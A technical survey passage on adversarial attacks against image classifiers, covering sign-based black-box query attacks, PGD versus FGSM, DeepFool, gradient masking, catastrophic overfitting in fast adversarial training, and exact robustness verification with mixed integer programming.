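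### Estimating only the signs

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best step depends only on the signs of g, not on the sizes of its entries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly asked how many queries it takes to find the signs alone, in an idealised case where each query returns the number of wrong signs in a guess. Each answer has d + 1 possible values and so carries at most log₂(d + 1) bits, while the full list of signs contains d bits. Finding every sign therefore takes at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries, and they prove that d queries are enough. For d = 268,203, this lower bound is about 14,900 queries.

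This lower limit applies to recovering all the signs, but an attack does not need all of them. The SignHunter algorithm starts with an arbitrary list of signs and flips them in blocks, first the whole list, then each half, then each quarter and so on. It keeps a flip if the loss does not fall. If the loss is linear, the full search matches FGSM after a number of queries proportional to d.

Suppose an incomplete search starts from random signs and has settled m equal blocks, and the gradient's entries are Gaussian. Within each block, right and wrong signs mostly cancel, leaving a contribution of about √(2/(πm)) · ε‖g‖₂ in size. Choosing the better sign for each block makes all m contributions positive, so they add up to √(2m/π) · ε‖g‖₂. FGSM gains √(2d/π) · ε‖g‖₂, so the incomplete search achieves √(m/d) of FGSM's gain, the same fraction as m random directions.

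Sign-only search thus has no built-in advantage for an unpredictable gradient, but it worked very well in practice. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, SignHunter fooled the network on every digit with an average of 12 queries. By the formula, 12 blocks out of 784 pixels would capture only 12% of the best gain, as much as an exact step with ε = 0.037. Something else must have helped, perhaps because the blocks matched real patterns in the gradient or because the loss is far from linear over such large steps. SignHunter also makes each measurement with a full-sized step, so every query tests a possible adversarial example.

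Across the three datasets and both norms, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report 3.8 times fewer failures and 2.5 times fewer queries than earlier methods. The main exception was ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget, where the bandit method needed fewer queries at success rates above about 35%. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget gains from making larger changes where the gradient is large, but a list of signs leaves out the gradient's size in each coordinate.

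Signs can also replace measurements of slope along random directions. This matters when the model returns only a label and the attacker works with r(u), the distance to the boundary along direction u. One query shows whether a small turn of u brings the boundary closer, but measuring by how much takes a search. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculated the accuracy of an estimate that adds up k perpendicular random directions, each with a plus or minus sign. Its expected squared alignment with the gradient of r is

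(1/d) · (1 + (2/π)(k − 1)), or about (2/π) · k/d.

Discarding the sizes of the measurements therefore reduces the alignment to about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times what full measurements would give. This factor is the alignment between a Gaussian gradient and its own sign vector, applied here within the subspace of measured directions. The attacker can make up for the loss by measuring 57% more directions.

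Using only the sign of the slope along each direction makes poor use of a good prior. With 200 directions on a CIFAR-10 picture, including another model's gradient as one of them helps only if its alignment is between 0.014 and 0.611. Above that range the estimate gets worse, because the prior receives the same weight as each of the 199 random directions. Even with a perfect prior, the estimate's alignment would be only 1/√200 ≈ 0.07. Ma and colleagues avoid this by measuring the size of the slope along the prior as well as its sign, and using signs alone only for the random directions.

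### Query costs in 2025 and 2026

An attacker who sees only the predicted labels still needs thousands of queries. Ma and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs and recorded the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation after a given number of queries. A "prior" here is the gradient of one other network.

| Network | Priors | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
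| ResNet-101 | none | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 1 | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 5 | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Swin Transformer | none | 86.4 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 9.9 |
| Swin Transformer | 1 | 69.4 | 39.4 | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 5 | 37.7 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

On ResNet-101, an attack with one prior finds a shorter perturbation in 2,000 queries than an attack without it finds in 5,000. On the Swin Transformer, one prior makes almost no difference to the perturbation's length after 10,000 queries, but five priors cut it to about a quarter.

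When the model returns probabilities, a few hundred queries are usually enough to fool it. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allowed at most 1,000 queries per picture at ε = 0.05. On ImageNet, the bandit method fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 87% of pictures, with a mean of 252 queries per success, and a vision transformer on 76%, with a mean of 320. On CIFAR-10, SignHunter succeeded on 99% of pictures, with a mean of 230 queries. The 1,000-query limit lowers these averages, so they are not directly comparable with those from 2018.

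Square Attack, the most efficient method in the ImageNet tests, does not estimate a gradient. It changes random square patches of the picture and keeps each change that helps the attack. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of pictures with a mean of 134 queries. A gradient estimate from 134 random directions would have an alignment of only about 0.03 with the true gradient in 150,528 dimensions, so the choice of patches probably supplies much of the information.

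A good prior can replace nearly all measurement of the gradient. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) trains a generative model in advance and then needs an average of 2.12 queries to make DenseNet-169 output a chosen wrong label, with a success rate of 93.7%. Two queries provide almost no information about a gradient with 150,528 entries. On DeiT-Base, a transformer, the same method needed 60 queries and succeeded on only 64% of images.

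Careful measurement still helps when there is no such prior. *GRAPE* (2026) refines its local gradient estimate before each step, and the next-best attack needs 3.3 times as many queries. On CIFAR-10, random search needs 9.4 times as many. Whether an attack estimates the sizes of the gradient's components or only their signs seems to matter less. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) searches the compressed image space of a generative model. In its tests, NES, which estimates sizes, and two sign-based methods all cut average accuracy to between 21% and 24% with 60 queries per step, and to between 12% and 14% with 120.

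Javeri and colleagues defend a model by making the attacker's estimated direction wrong. Their defence keeps the predicted label but alters the returned probabilities, so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points away from the true one. On CIFAR-10, SignHunter's success rate fell from 99% to 14.5%, and Square Attack's from 99.4% to 30.7%.

The measured angles seem too small to explain the failed attacks. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the inferred gradient was on average 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. Since cos 28° = 0.88, a step along the inferred gradient would lose only 12% of the gain. An attack that tries random directions and keeps those that seem to help would misjudge about 28/180, or 16%, of small steps. Neither error should stop an attack that tolerates an alignment of 0.1. The attacks that still succeeded took a mean of only 11 queries,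 down from 112, which suggests that the search either succeeds almost at once or gets stuck. The altered probabilities may create false peaks that trap the search, and measuring the angle at a single point would not reveal them.

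## When does a single gradient step fail, and what do more steps recover?

Even an exact gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the point where the attacker computes it. FGSM uses that gradient to take one step across the whole perturbation budget, but the slope can change along the way.

### The error of the linear approximation

For a smooth loss, the second-order expansion shows how large the error is:

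L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, a d by d table of second derivatives, which measure how fast each slope changes as each input number changes. Doubling δ doubles the linear term, g·δ, but quadruples the curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, so the linear estimate is most accurate for short steps.

"Short" here refers to ℓ2 length. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the curvature term is at most ½β‖δ‖₂². Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that among perturbations of the same ℓ∞ size, the linear approximation is more accurate for those with a smaller ℓ2 length. (Their printed expansion omits the factor ½.) FGSM does badly by this standard because it moves every input number by the full ε, which gives the perturbation an ℓ2 length of ε√d, the longest that the ℓ∞ budget allows.

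Take a loss that depends on two input numbers and equals zero at the original picture:

L(δ) = δ₁ − 4δ₁² + δ₂, with δ₁ and δ₂ both between −0.5 and 0.5.

The gradient at δ = 0 is (1, 1), so FGSM moves to (0.5, 0.5), and the linear estimate of the gain is 1. The actual gain is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0, because the curvature term cancels the linear gain. The true maximum is 0.5625, at (0.125, 0.5). FGSM moved both coordinates in the right direction, but it moved the first one four times as far as it should have.

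The logits of a ReLU network are linear inside each region of the input space, so they have no curvature of this kind, but their slopes change abruptly where a unit switches on or off. Suppose L(δ) = δ − 3·ReLU(δ − 0.1), again with a budget of 0.5. The slope is 1 up to δ = 0.1 and −2 beyond it. FGSM steps to 0.5 and lowers the loss by 0.7, although a step of 0.1 would have raised it by 0.1. The second derivative at the starting point is zero, so it doesn't reveal that the slope is about to change.

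A larger ε doesn't necessarily make a single step succeed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a value of ε at which FGSM would fool their networks on every image, but on some datasets even a very large value was not enough.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes. For an ℓ∞ budget, the version that Mądry and colleagues use runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ at random, with every entry between −ε and ε. (Some versions start from δ = 0.)
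2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ, the current point.
3. Add α·sign(g) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project δ back into the budget by setting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Then clip x + δ so that every pixel stays within its range.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until N steps are complete.
6. If there is time, return to line 1 for a new random start, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

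Under an ℓ2 budget, line 3 adds a step of length α along g, and line 4 shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

In the two-number example, PGD with α = 0.1 starts at zero and moves to (0.1, 0.1), then (0.2, 0.2). The slope in δ₁ is now 1 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.6, so the next step takes δ₁ back to 0.1 while δ₂ continues to 0.3. After five steps, δ₂ has reached its limit of 0.5, and from then on δ₁ alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 while the gain alternates between 0.56 and 0.54. With α = 0.01, the attack needs 50 steps and ends at a gain of 0.5624, almost the maximum.

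Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so N steps from each of R starts require N × R times as much computation as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network they had trained on PGD examples, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01. The network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly.

| Attack | Gradients per digit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
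| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Leaving aside the 1.2% of digits that the network misread without any attack, FGSM fooled it on about 3% and the longest attack on about 9.5%. Forty steps are too few, possibly in part because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel only 0.4, and a pixel that starts at one edge of its budget has to move 0.6 to reach the other.

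The gap was wider in absolute terms on CIFAR-10. A network trained the same way kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

### Do separate starts reach the same height?

PGD can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from many random starts around the same picture. In 20 runs, the loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values. They then ran it from 100,000 starts on each of five pictures from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered closely, without extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

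The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original picture, so the first-order estimate would have ruled them out. The perturbations' correlation with that gradient weakened as the budget grew.

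Mądry and colleagues concluded that a model that resists PGD probably resists any attack that relies on gradients alone. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. If PGD reached such a maximum from more than about 0.003% of starting points, 100,000 starts would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it. But a maximum reached from far fewer starting points could still be the true worst case, so similar losses across runs don't show that PGD found it. Exact solvers can measure how close the runs come to the optimum.

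Their accuracy figures also qualify the result. On MNIST, using 20 starts instead of 1 lowered accuracy by 2.8 points at 40 steps, so on some digits the starting point decided whether the attack succeeded. Attacks that reach similar losses can still end on different sides of the decision boundary.

### Sign steps, gradient steps and adaptive steps

Line 3 of the algorithm could use a different step rule. A raw-gradient step adds α·g, so it moves further where the slope is steep. An adaptive step divides each entry of g by a measure of how large that entry has been so far. AdaGrad, an optimiser used to train models, divides each entry by the root mean square of its past values and shrinks the steps in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number.

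The table compares the three rules on the two-number example, with α = 0.1 and a start at zero. The maximum gain is 0.5625.

| Step rule | Gain after 5 steps | Gain after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Raw gradient | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| AdaGrad | 0.39 | 0.5625 |

The raw gradient works better because its steps shrink as δ₁ nears the peak, whereas a sign step stays the same size however flat the loss is, so it can keep moving back and forth across the peak. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this movement around a peak inside the perturbation budget, and they proposed replacing the sign vector with the stretched gradient.

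This example makes raw gradients look better than they are, though, because its slopes happen to be close to 1. Dividing the loss by 1,000 would make each raw-gradient step 1,000 times shorter and leave the sign steps unchanged. Slopes vary this much in real losses. In two-class logistic regression, for example, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is 0.5 at the decision boundary but about 0.00005 when the model is right with a score of 10. A raw-gradient attack with a fixed α would therefore barely change a picture that the model classifies correctly and confidently.

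Stretching the gradient to a fixed length solves this problem, but the stretched step can exceed the ℓ∞ budget. Projection then cuts the largest entries down to ε and leaves the small ones unchanged. Cheng and colleagues describe the result as partly distorted, compared with the full distortion of the sign vector. If the step is long enough to push every entry past its limit, projection turns it into FGSM's step. Sign steps also suit the ℓ∞ budget when the loss is nearly linear, because every entry then reaches its limit at the same time.

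Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, put the rules into one family. They write a step as

α · V^(−½) · g,

where V is a diagonal matrix with one positive entry per input number. If each entry of V is the square of the current gradient entry, the division leaves only the sign, and the method is PGD. If each entry is the average of all past squares, the method is AdaGrad. PGD is therefore an adaptive method that remembers nothing before the current step. They note that such steps can fail to converge even on simple convex problems.

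Tao and colleagues' own attack, AdaMI, adds momentum by replacing g with a running sum in which older gradients gradually fade, and it computes V from the squares of that sum. They prove that AdaMI converges at the best possible rate on convex problems. For an attacker, who maximises the loss, a convex problem is one where the loss has a single dome-shaped peak, like the one in the example. A network's loss has many peaks, so the theorem does not show that AdaMI finds the worst perturbation. The researchers mainly tested whether the perturbations fool other networks, and on that test a variant of their method beat the other optimisation-based attacks they tried.

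### Repeated linearisation: DeepFool

*DeepFool* applies the same principle to the minimal perturbation. For a linear two-class model f, the distance formula gives the shortest step to the boundary directly. For a nonlinear f, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pretend at each step that the model is linear:

1. At the current point, compute f and its gradient ∇f.
2. Take the shortest step that would bring the linear approximation to zero, −f·∇f/‖∇f‖₂².
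3. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.
4. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps tend to converge on the boundary without crossing it.

With several classes, line 2 estimates the distance to every rival class and moves towards the nearest. In the two-class case, the method is a form of Newton's method, the standard way of solving f = 0 by following tangents.

Suppose that in the two-number example the label changes when the loss has risen by 0.3. The first step reaches (0.15, 0.15), where the loss has risen by 0.21. The second reaches about (0.133, 0.237), where the rise is 0.299, and a third closes the remaining gap. The resulting perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.272. The shortest one that reaches the boundary is about (0.083, 0.245), with a length of 0.258, so the method's perturbation is about 5% longer than necessary, or about 7.5% after the final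 enlargement. The method finds a nearby point on the boundary but does not check whether another is nearer, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee a minimum.

On a CIFAR-10 network, *DeepFool*'s perturbations averaged 2.3% of the picture's length, compared with 2.4% for the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues. *DeepFool* took about 1.1 seconds per picture, and L-BFGS took more than 50. FGSM took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations averaged 12%, under the same handicaps as in the test on handwritten digits. All three methods could miss the smallest adversarial perturbation, so the lengths they found are upper bounds on the minimum.

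### Gradient masking

More steps help as long as each gradient reasonably reflects how the loss changes nearby. In gradient masking, the gradient carries little useful information even though adversarial examples exist near the input. The loss may be almost flat around the input, as in the saturated malware detectors of Biggio and colleagues, or so jagged that the local slope is a poor indicator of the wider trend.

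A small ripple is enough to cause the jagged kind. Take a single input number with

L(δ) = δ − 0.02·sin(100δ)

and a budget of 0.5. Over the whole range the loss climbs steadily from about −0.5 to 0.5. The ripple is only 0.02 high, but it is steep, and the slope at δ = 0 is 1 − 2 = −1. FGSM therefore moves to −0.5 and lowers the loss by about 0.5, when the opposite step would have raised it by as much. PGD with very small steps does little better from the same start, because it stops on a ripple with a gain of 0.007. A new random start may land nearer the top. An attacker who ignores the gradient and compares the loss at 0 and 0.1 measures a slope of 1.1, which has the right sign. For this reason a black-box attack with wide measurements can succeed against a masked model where a white-box attack fails.

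Tramèr and colleagues found distorted loss surfaces in networks trained on single-step attacks. They plotted the loss around ImageNet photographs along the sign of the network's own gradient and along a perpendicular direction taken from a different network. The surface curved sharply close to the photograph, so single-step attacks using the network's own gradient produced harmless perturbations even though the other network's direction was adversarial.

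Such a model shows two signs of masking. The first is a large gap between the loss that PGD reaches and the loss that FGSM reaches. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) uses this gap, which is small early in single-step training and large once masking sets in. The second is a transferred attack that beats a white-box one, since an attacker with more information should do at least as well. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues doesn't show this second sign. FGSM cut its accuracy to 56.1% with the network's own gradient, but only to 67.0% with the gradient of an independently trained copy.

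Gradients are also less reliable when inputs are discrete, as in text. A word cannot change by a tiny amount, so the gradient at the original input may poorly predict the loss after a word changes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In adversarial training, the trainer has to attack every picture, so the speed of the attack matters. Training with N steps of PGD takes roughly N times as long as usual, while FGSM would take about twice as long. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tried FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, then attacked the trained networks using PGD with 50 steps and 10 starts.

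| Training attack | Step size | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | not given | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

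They named the failure in the first and fourth rows catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists the single-step attack it trains on, but its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, often within one pass over the data.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a network through the collapse, at around the 23rd pass. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so one step raised the loss nearly as much as many steps did.

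Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM reaches. A network can do this by becoming robust, or by curving the loss surface so that FGSM's step ends where the loss is low, as in the two-number example. The second solution is called gradient masking, and the training loss does not penalise it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found the same collapse at ε = 10/255 in a network small enough to show the mechanism, with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Its outputs on an ordinary picture were mostly negative, so most of the ReLUs after it stayed off. Faint random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient almost completely. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 back to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse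 to particular filters in deep networks.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start protects the network by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples pushed into the corners of the allowed region, where every pixel moves by exactly ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety inside the region made no difference.

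They argue that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. If an attack starts at a uniformly random point, takes a sign step of size α and then clips the result to the budget, the average squared length of the perturbation is

d · (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

For α = 1.25ε, the root of this is 0.89ε√d, about 11% shorter than FGSM's perturbation. For α = 2ε it is ε√d, exactly as long as FGSM's. Those are the step sizes in the third and fourth rows of the table, one of which worked while the other collapsed. Shortening FGSM's step to 7/255 without any randomness did about as well as the random start, with 45.4% accuracy under PGD against 45.6%. (Both runs used early stopping, which halts training before a collapse.)

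A shorter step delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. With a random start, robust accuracy still fell to 0% at ε = 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass over the data to the 70th.

### Keeping the loss locally linear

If single steps fail because the loss stops being linear, training can penalise the loss of linearity directly. GradAlign, the method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds the penalty

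1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η)),

where η is a random point within the budget and g(x) is the gradient at x. It depends only on the gradient's direction, so a network cannot reduce it by making the gradient smaller. The penalty prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 passes. The drawback is that training has to differentiate through a gradient, which made it about three times slower than FGSM training.

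Gradient alignment shows whether a single step is a good attack, but it does not measure robustness. The logistic regression on 3s and 7s is linear, so its gradients align perfectly, yet FGSM easily fooled it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps. Durgule trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST using PGD, once with ε = 0.1 and once with ε = 0.2. Early in an attack, the average cosine was 0.758 for the ε = 0.1 network and 0.198 for the ε = 0.2 network. Yet at a test budget of 0.2, the ε = 0.1 network kept 8.35% accuracy and the ε = 0.2 network kept 68.24%.

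The experiment doesn't support so sharp a contrast, because Durgule recorded the cosines during attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks were almost equally robust, with accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. It does show, for one small architecture, that networks with nearly the same robustness can have very different alignment.

GradAlign still works, but methods that need less compute now perform as well. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods with the same architecture and settings at ε = 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy estimated by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. LIET removes label information during training to prevent the collapse, and N-FGSM adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step.

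| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time (seconds) | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 | 19.77% | 28,573 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 17.87% | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 14.87% | 8,109 |

N-FGSM nearly matches GradAlign on CIFAR-10 in about a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, GradAlign took longer than PGD training and did worse. The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on a validation set. That version usually predates the collapse, so plain FGSM training doesn't show 0% here.

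### What happens during the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every few dozen batches instead of once per pass. The sudden drop took about 75 batches. In the 200 to 300 batches before it, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32, so the loss of linearity came first, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account requires. Testing with a few steps can be as misleading as testing with one. After the collapse, the network had a robust accuracy of 86% against PGD with three steps of 2/255, although PGD with ten steps attacked it successfully.

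Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. The training loss therefore provides almost no pressure to return to the robust weights. To recover from a collapse, Pan resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best.

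With an added penalty on the difference between the logits for ordinary and perturbed images, this method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them, though Pan calculates that this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. Resets don't prevent plain FGSM training from failing, because the average eventually drifts there too.

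Researchers still disagree about what the collapsed network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, with the FGSM pattern as the trigger. Either could be true alongside the loss of linearity, since a network that recognises FGSM's pattern does not have to resist other perturbations. *SORA* (2026) sorts the remedies in use into added noise, penalties during training and step sizes that adapt to each picture.

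## How close do gradient attacks come to the exact worst case?

When many runs of PGD reach similar losses, they may all have missed the same higher maximum. For some networks, an exact solver can either find a misclassified input within the budget or prove that none exists. Comparisons with such solvers show that gradient attacks usually come close to the worst case but sometimes fail to find a misclassified input when one exists.

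### Why the exact problem is hard

Let f_c be the logit of the correct class and f_k the logit of another class k. For each k, an exact verifier minimises the correct class's lead, f_c(x + δ) − f_k(x + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. If every minimum is positive, the model is robust at x to perturbations of this size.

If we knew which ReLUs in a network were on and which were off, the lead would be a linear function of δ. Minimising it would then be a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables. But each ReLU can be on or off, so n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ linear programs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Many of these combinations cannot occur, but an exact search has to find out which ones.

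Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. The problem is in NP because one forward pass is enough to check a proposed input. They showed that it is as hard as any problem in NP by translating 3-SAT into it.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not C" becomes 1 − C, and a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

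1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. With m clauses, the outputs add up to m only if every clause holds. The inputs must also stay away from values between 0 and 1. The expression q − ReLU(2q − 1) is positive for all of those values and zero at 0 and 1, so we can subtract it from the total for every variable. (The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this step also accepts values in between, so their proof needs this correction.)

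Suppose an attacker starts with every input at 0.5 and has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The attacker can raise the total to m exactly when the formula has a solution, so a perfect attack would solve 3-SAT.

NP-completeness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for verification exists only if P = NP. That question is open, so NP-completeness does not prove that verification takes exponential time. It also concerns the hardest networks of each size, and particular networks can be much easier. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), has 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them, with a limit of about 100 seconds each.

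### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn verification into a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take one ReLU with input z and output v = max(z, 0), and suppose that z stays between l and u for every permitted perturbation, where l is negative and u positive. They add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

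v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force v = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. If a = 1, the second and fourth force v = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the ReLU is on. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the budget is stable and needs no binary variable. To find the minimal ℓ∞ perturbation instead, the solver minimises t subject to −t ≤ δᵢ ≤ t for every input coordinate i.

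The quickest way to get l and u is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, the range is w·x + b ± ε‖w‖₁. These limits are exact, because a sign step reaches them. In later layers the ranges are too wide, because the calculation lets every neuron in the previous layer take its own worst value at once, and usually no single δ produces all of those values.

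Linear programming gives tighter ranges but takes longer, so Tjeng and colleagues use it only for ReLUs that interval arithmetic leaves undetermined. When they widened the ranges by replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two in absolute value, the mean time per digit on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

### Branch and bound

A solver can often rule out many combinations of ReLU states together. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the four constraints reduce to

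v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of v against z, these describe a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU. The relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program. It allows every real perturbation and some impossible network states as well, so its minimum can only be too low. Branch and bound works as follows:

1. Minimise the lead in the relaxed problem. If the minimum is positive, discard this case.
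2. Otherwise, run the real network at the δ where the minimum occurs. If the network errs, stop, because this δ is an adversarial perturbation.
3. If it does not err, choose an undetermined ReLU and split the case in two, with that ReLU on in one and off in the other.
4. Repeat until no cases remain, which proves robustness.

Suppose a single input number can change by at most 1 and the lead is

1 − 2·ReLU(δ) + 4·ReLU(δ − 0.3).

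The true minimum is 0.4, at δ = 0.3. The relaxation allows ReLU(0.3) to be as large as 0.65 and gives a minimum of −0.3, which is too low to determine whether the true minimum is positive. Splitting on the first ReLU gives a minimum of 1 when it is off and 0.4 when it is on. Both are positive, so the proof is complete without splitting on the second ReLU.

In the worst case, the solver has to split on every ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues, using eight processors, found that in practice the solve time depends less on the size of the network than on the number of unstable ReLUs. The perturbation budget is 0.1 for the MNIST networks below and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 network.

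| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable on average | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Robustness bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, MNIST | Robustness bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Robustness bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | Robustness bounds | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 |

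For the first network, more than 95% of digits needed no splitting. The solver can also save time by proving early that some incorrect classes can never score highest. It eliminated about seven incorrect classes per picture on the residual network and none on the fully connected one. However, the residual network misclassifies 73% of pictures before any attack.

### Bounds from both sides

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. A relaxation gives a lower bound, which is the largest budget at which it can prove robustness. If an attack succeeds at 0.10 and a relaxation proves that no perturbation below 0.05 can succeed, the minimal perturbation lies between the two. The gap could come from a poor attack or a loose relaxation, and we need the exact value to tell which.

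Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact size of the smallest adversarial perturbation for 100 digits on small fully connected networks that had no robustness training. For ℓ∞, the best lower bound from a relaxation was less than half of the exact value, and the gap was wider for deeper networks. The relaxation therefore estimated the worst case less accurately than a good attack usually does.

Training can make the lower bounds much tighter. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) add a loss computed from the worst logits that interval arithmetic allows. Their MNIST networks had a verified error rate of 8.05% at ε = 0.3, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. Verified error counts every picture without a proof of robustness, so it is an upper bound on the true error under attack.

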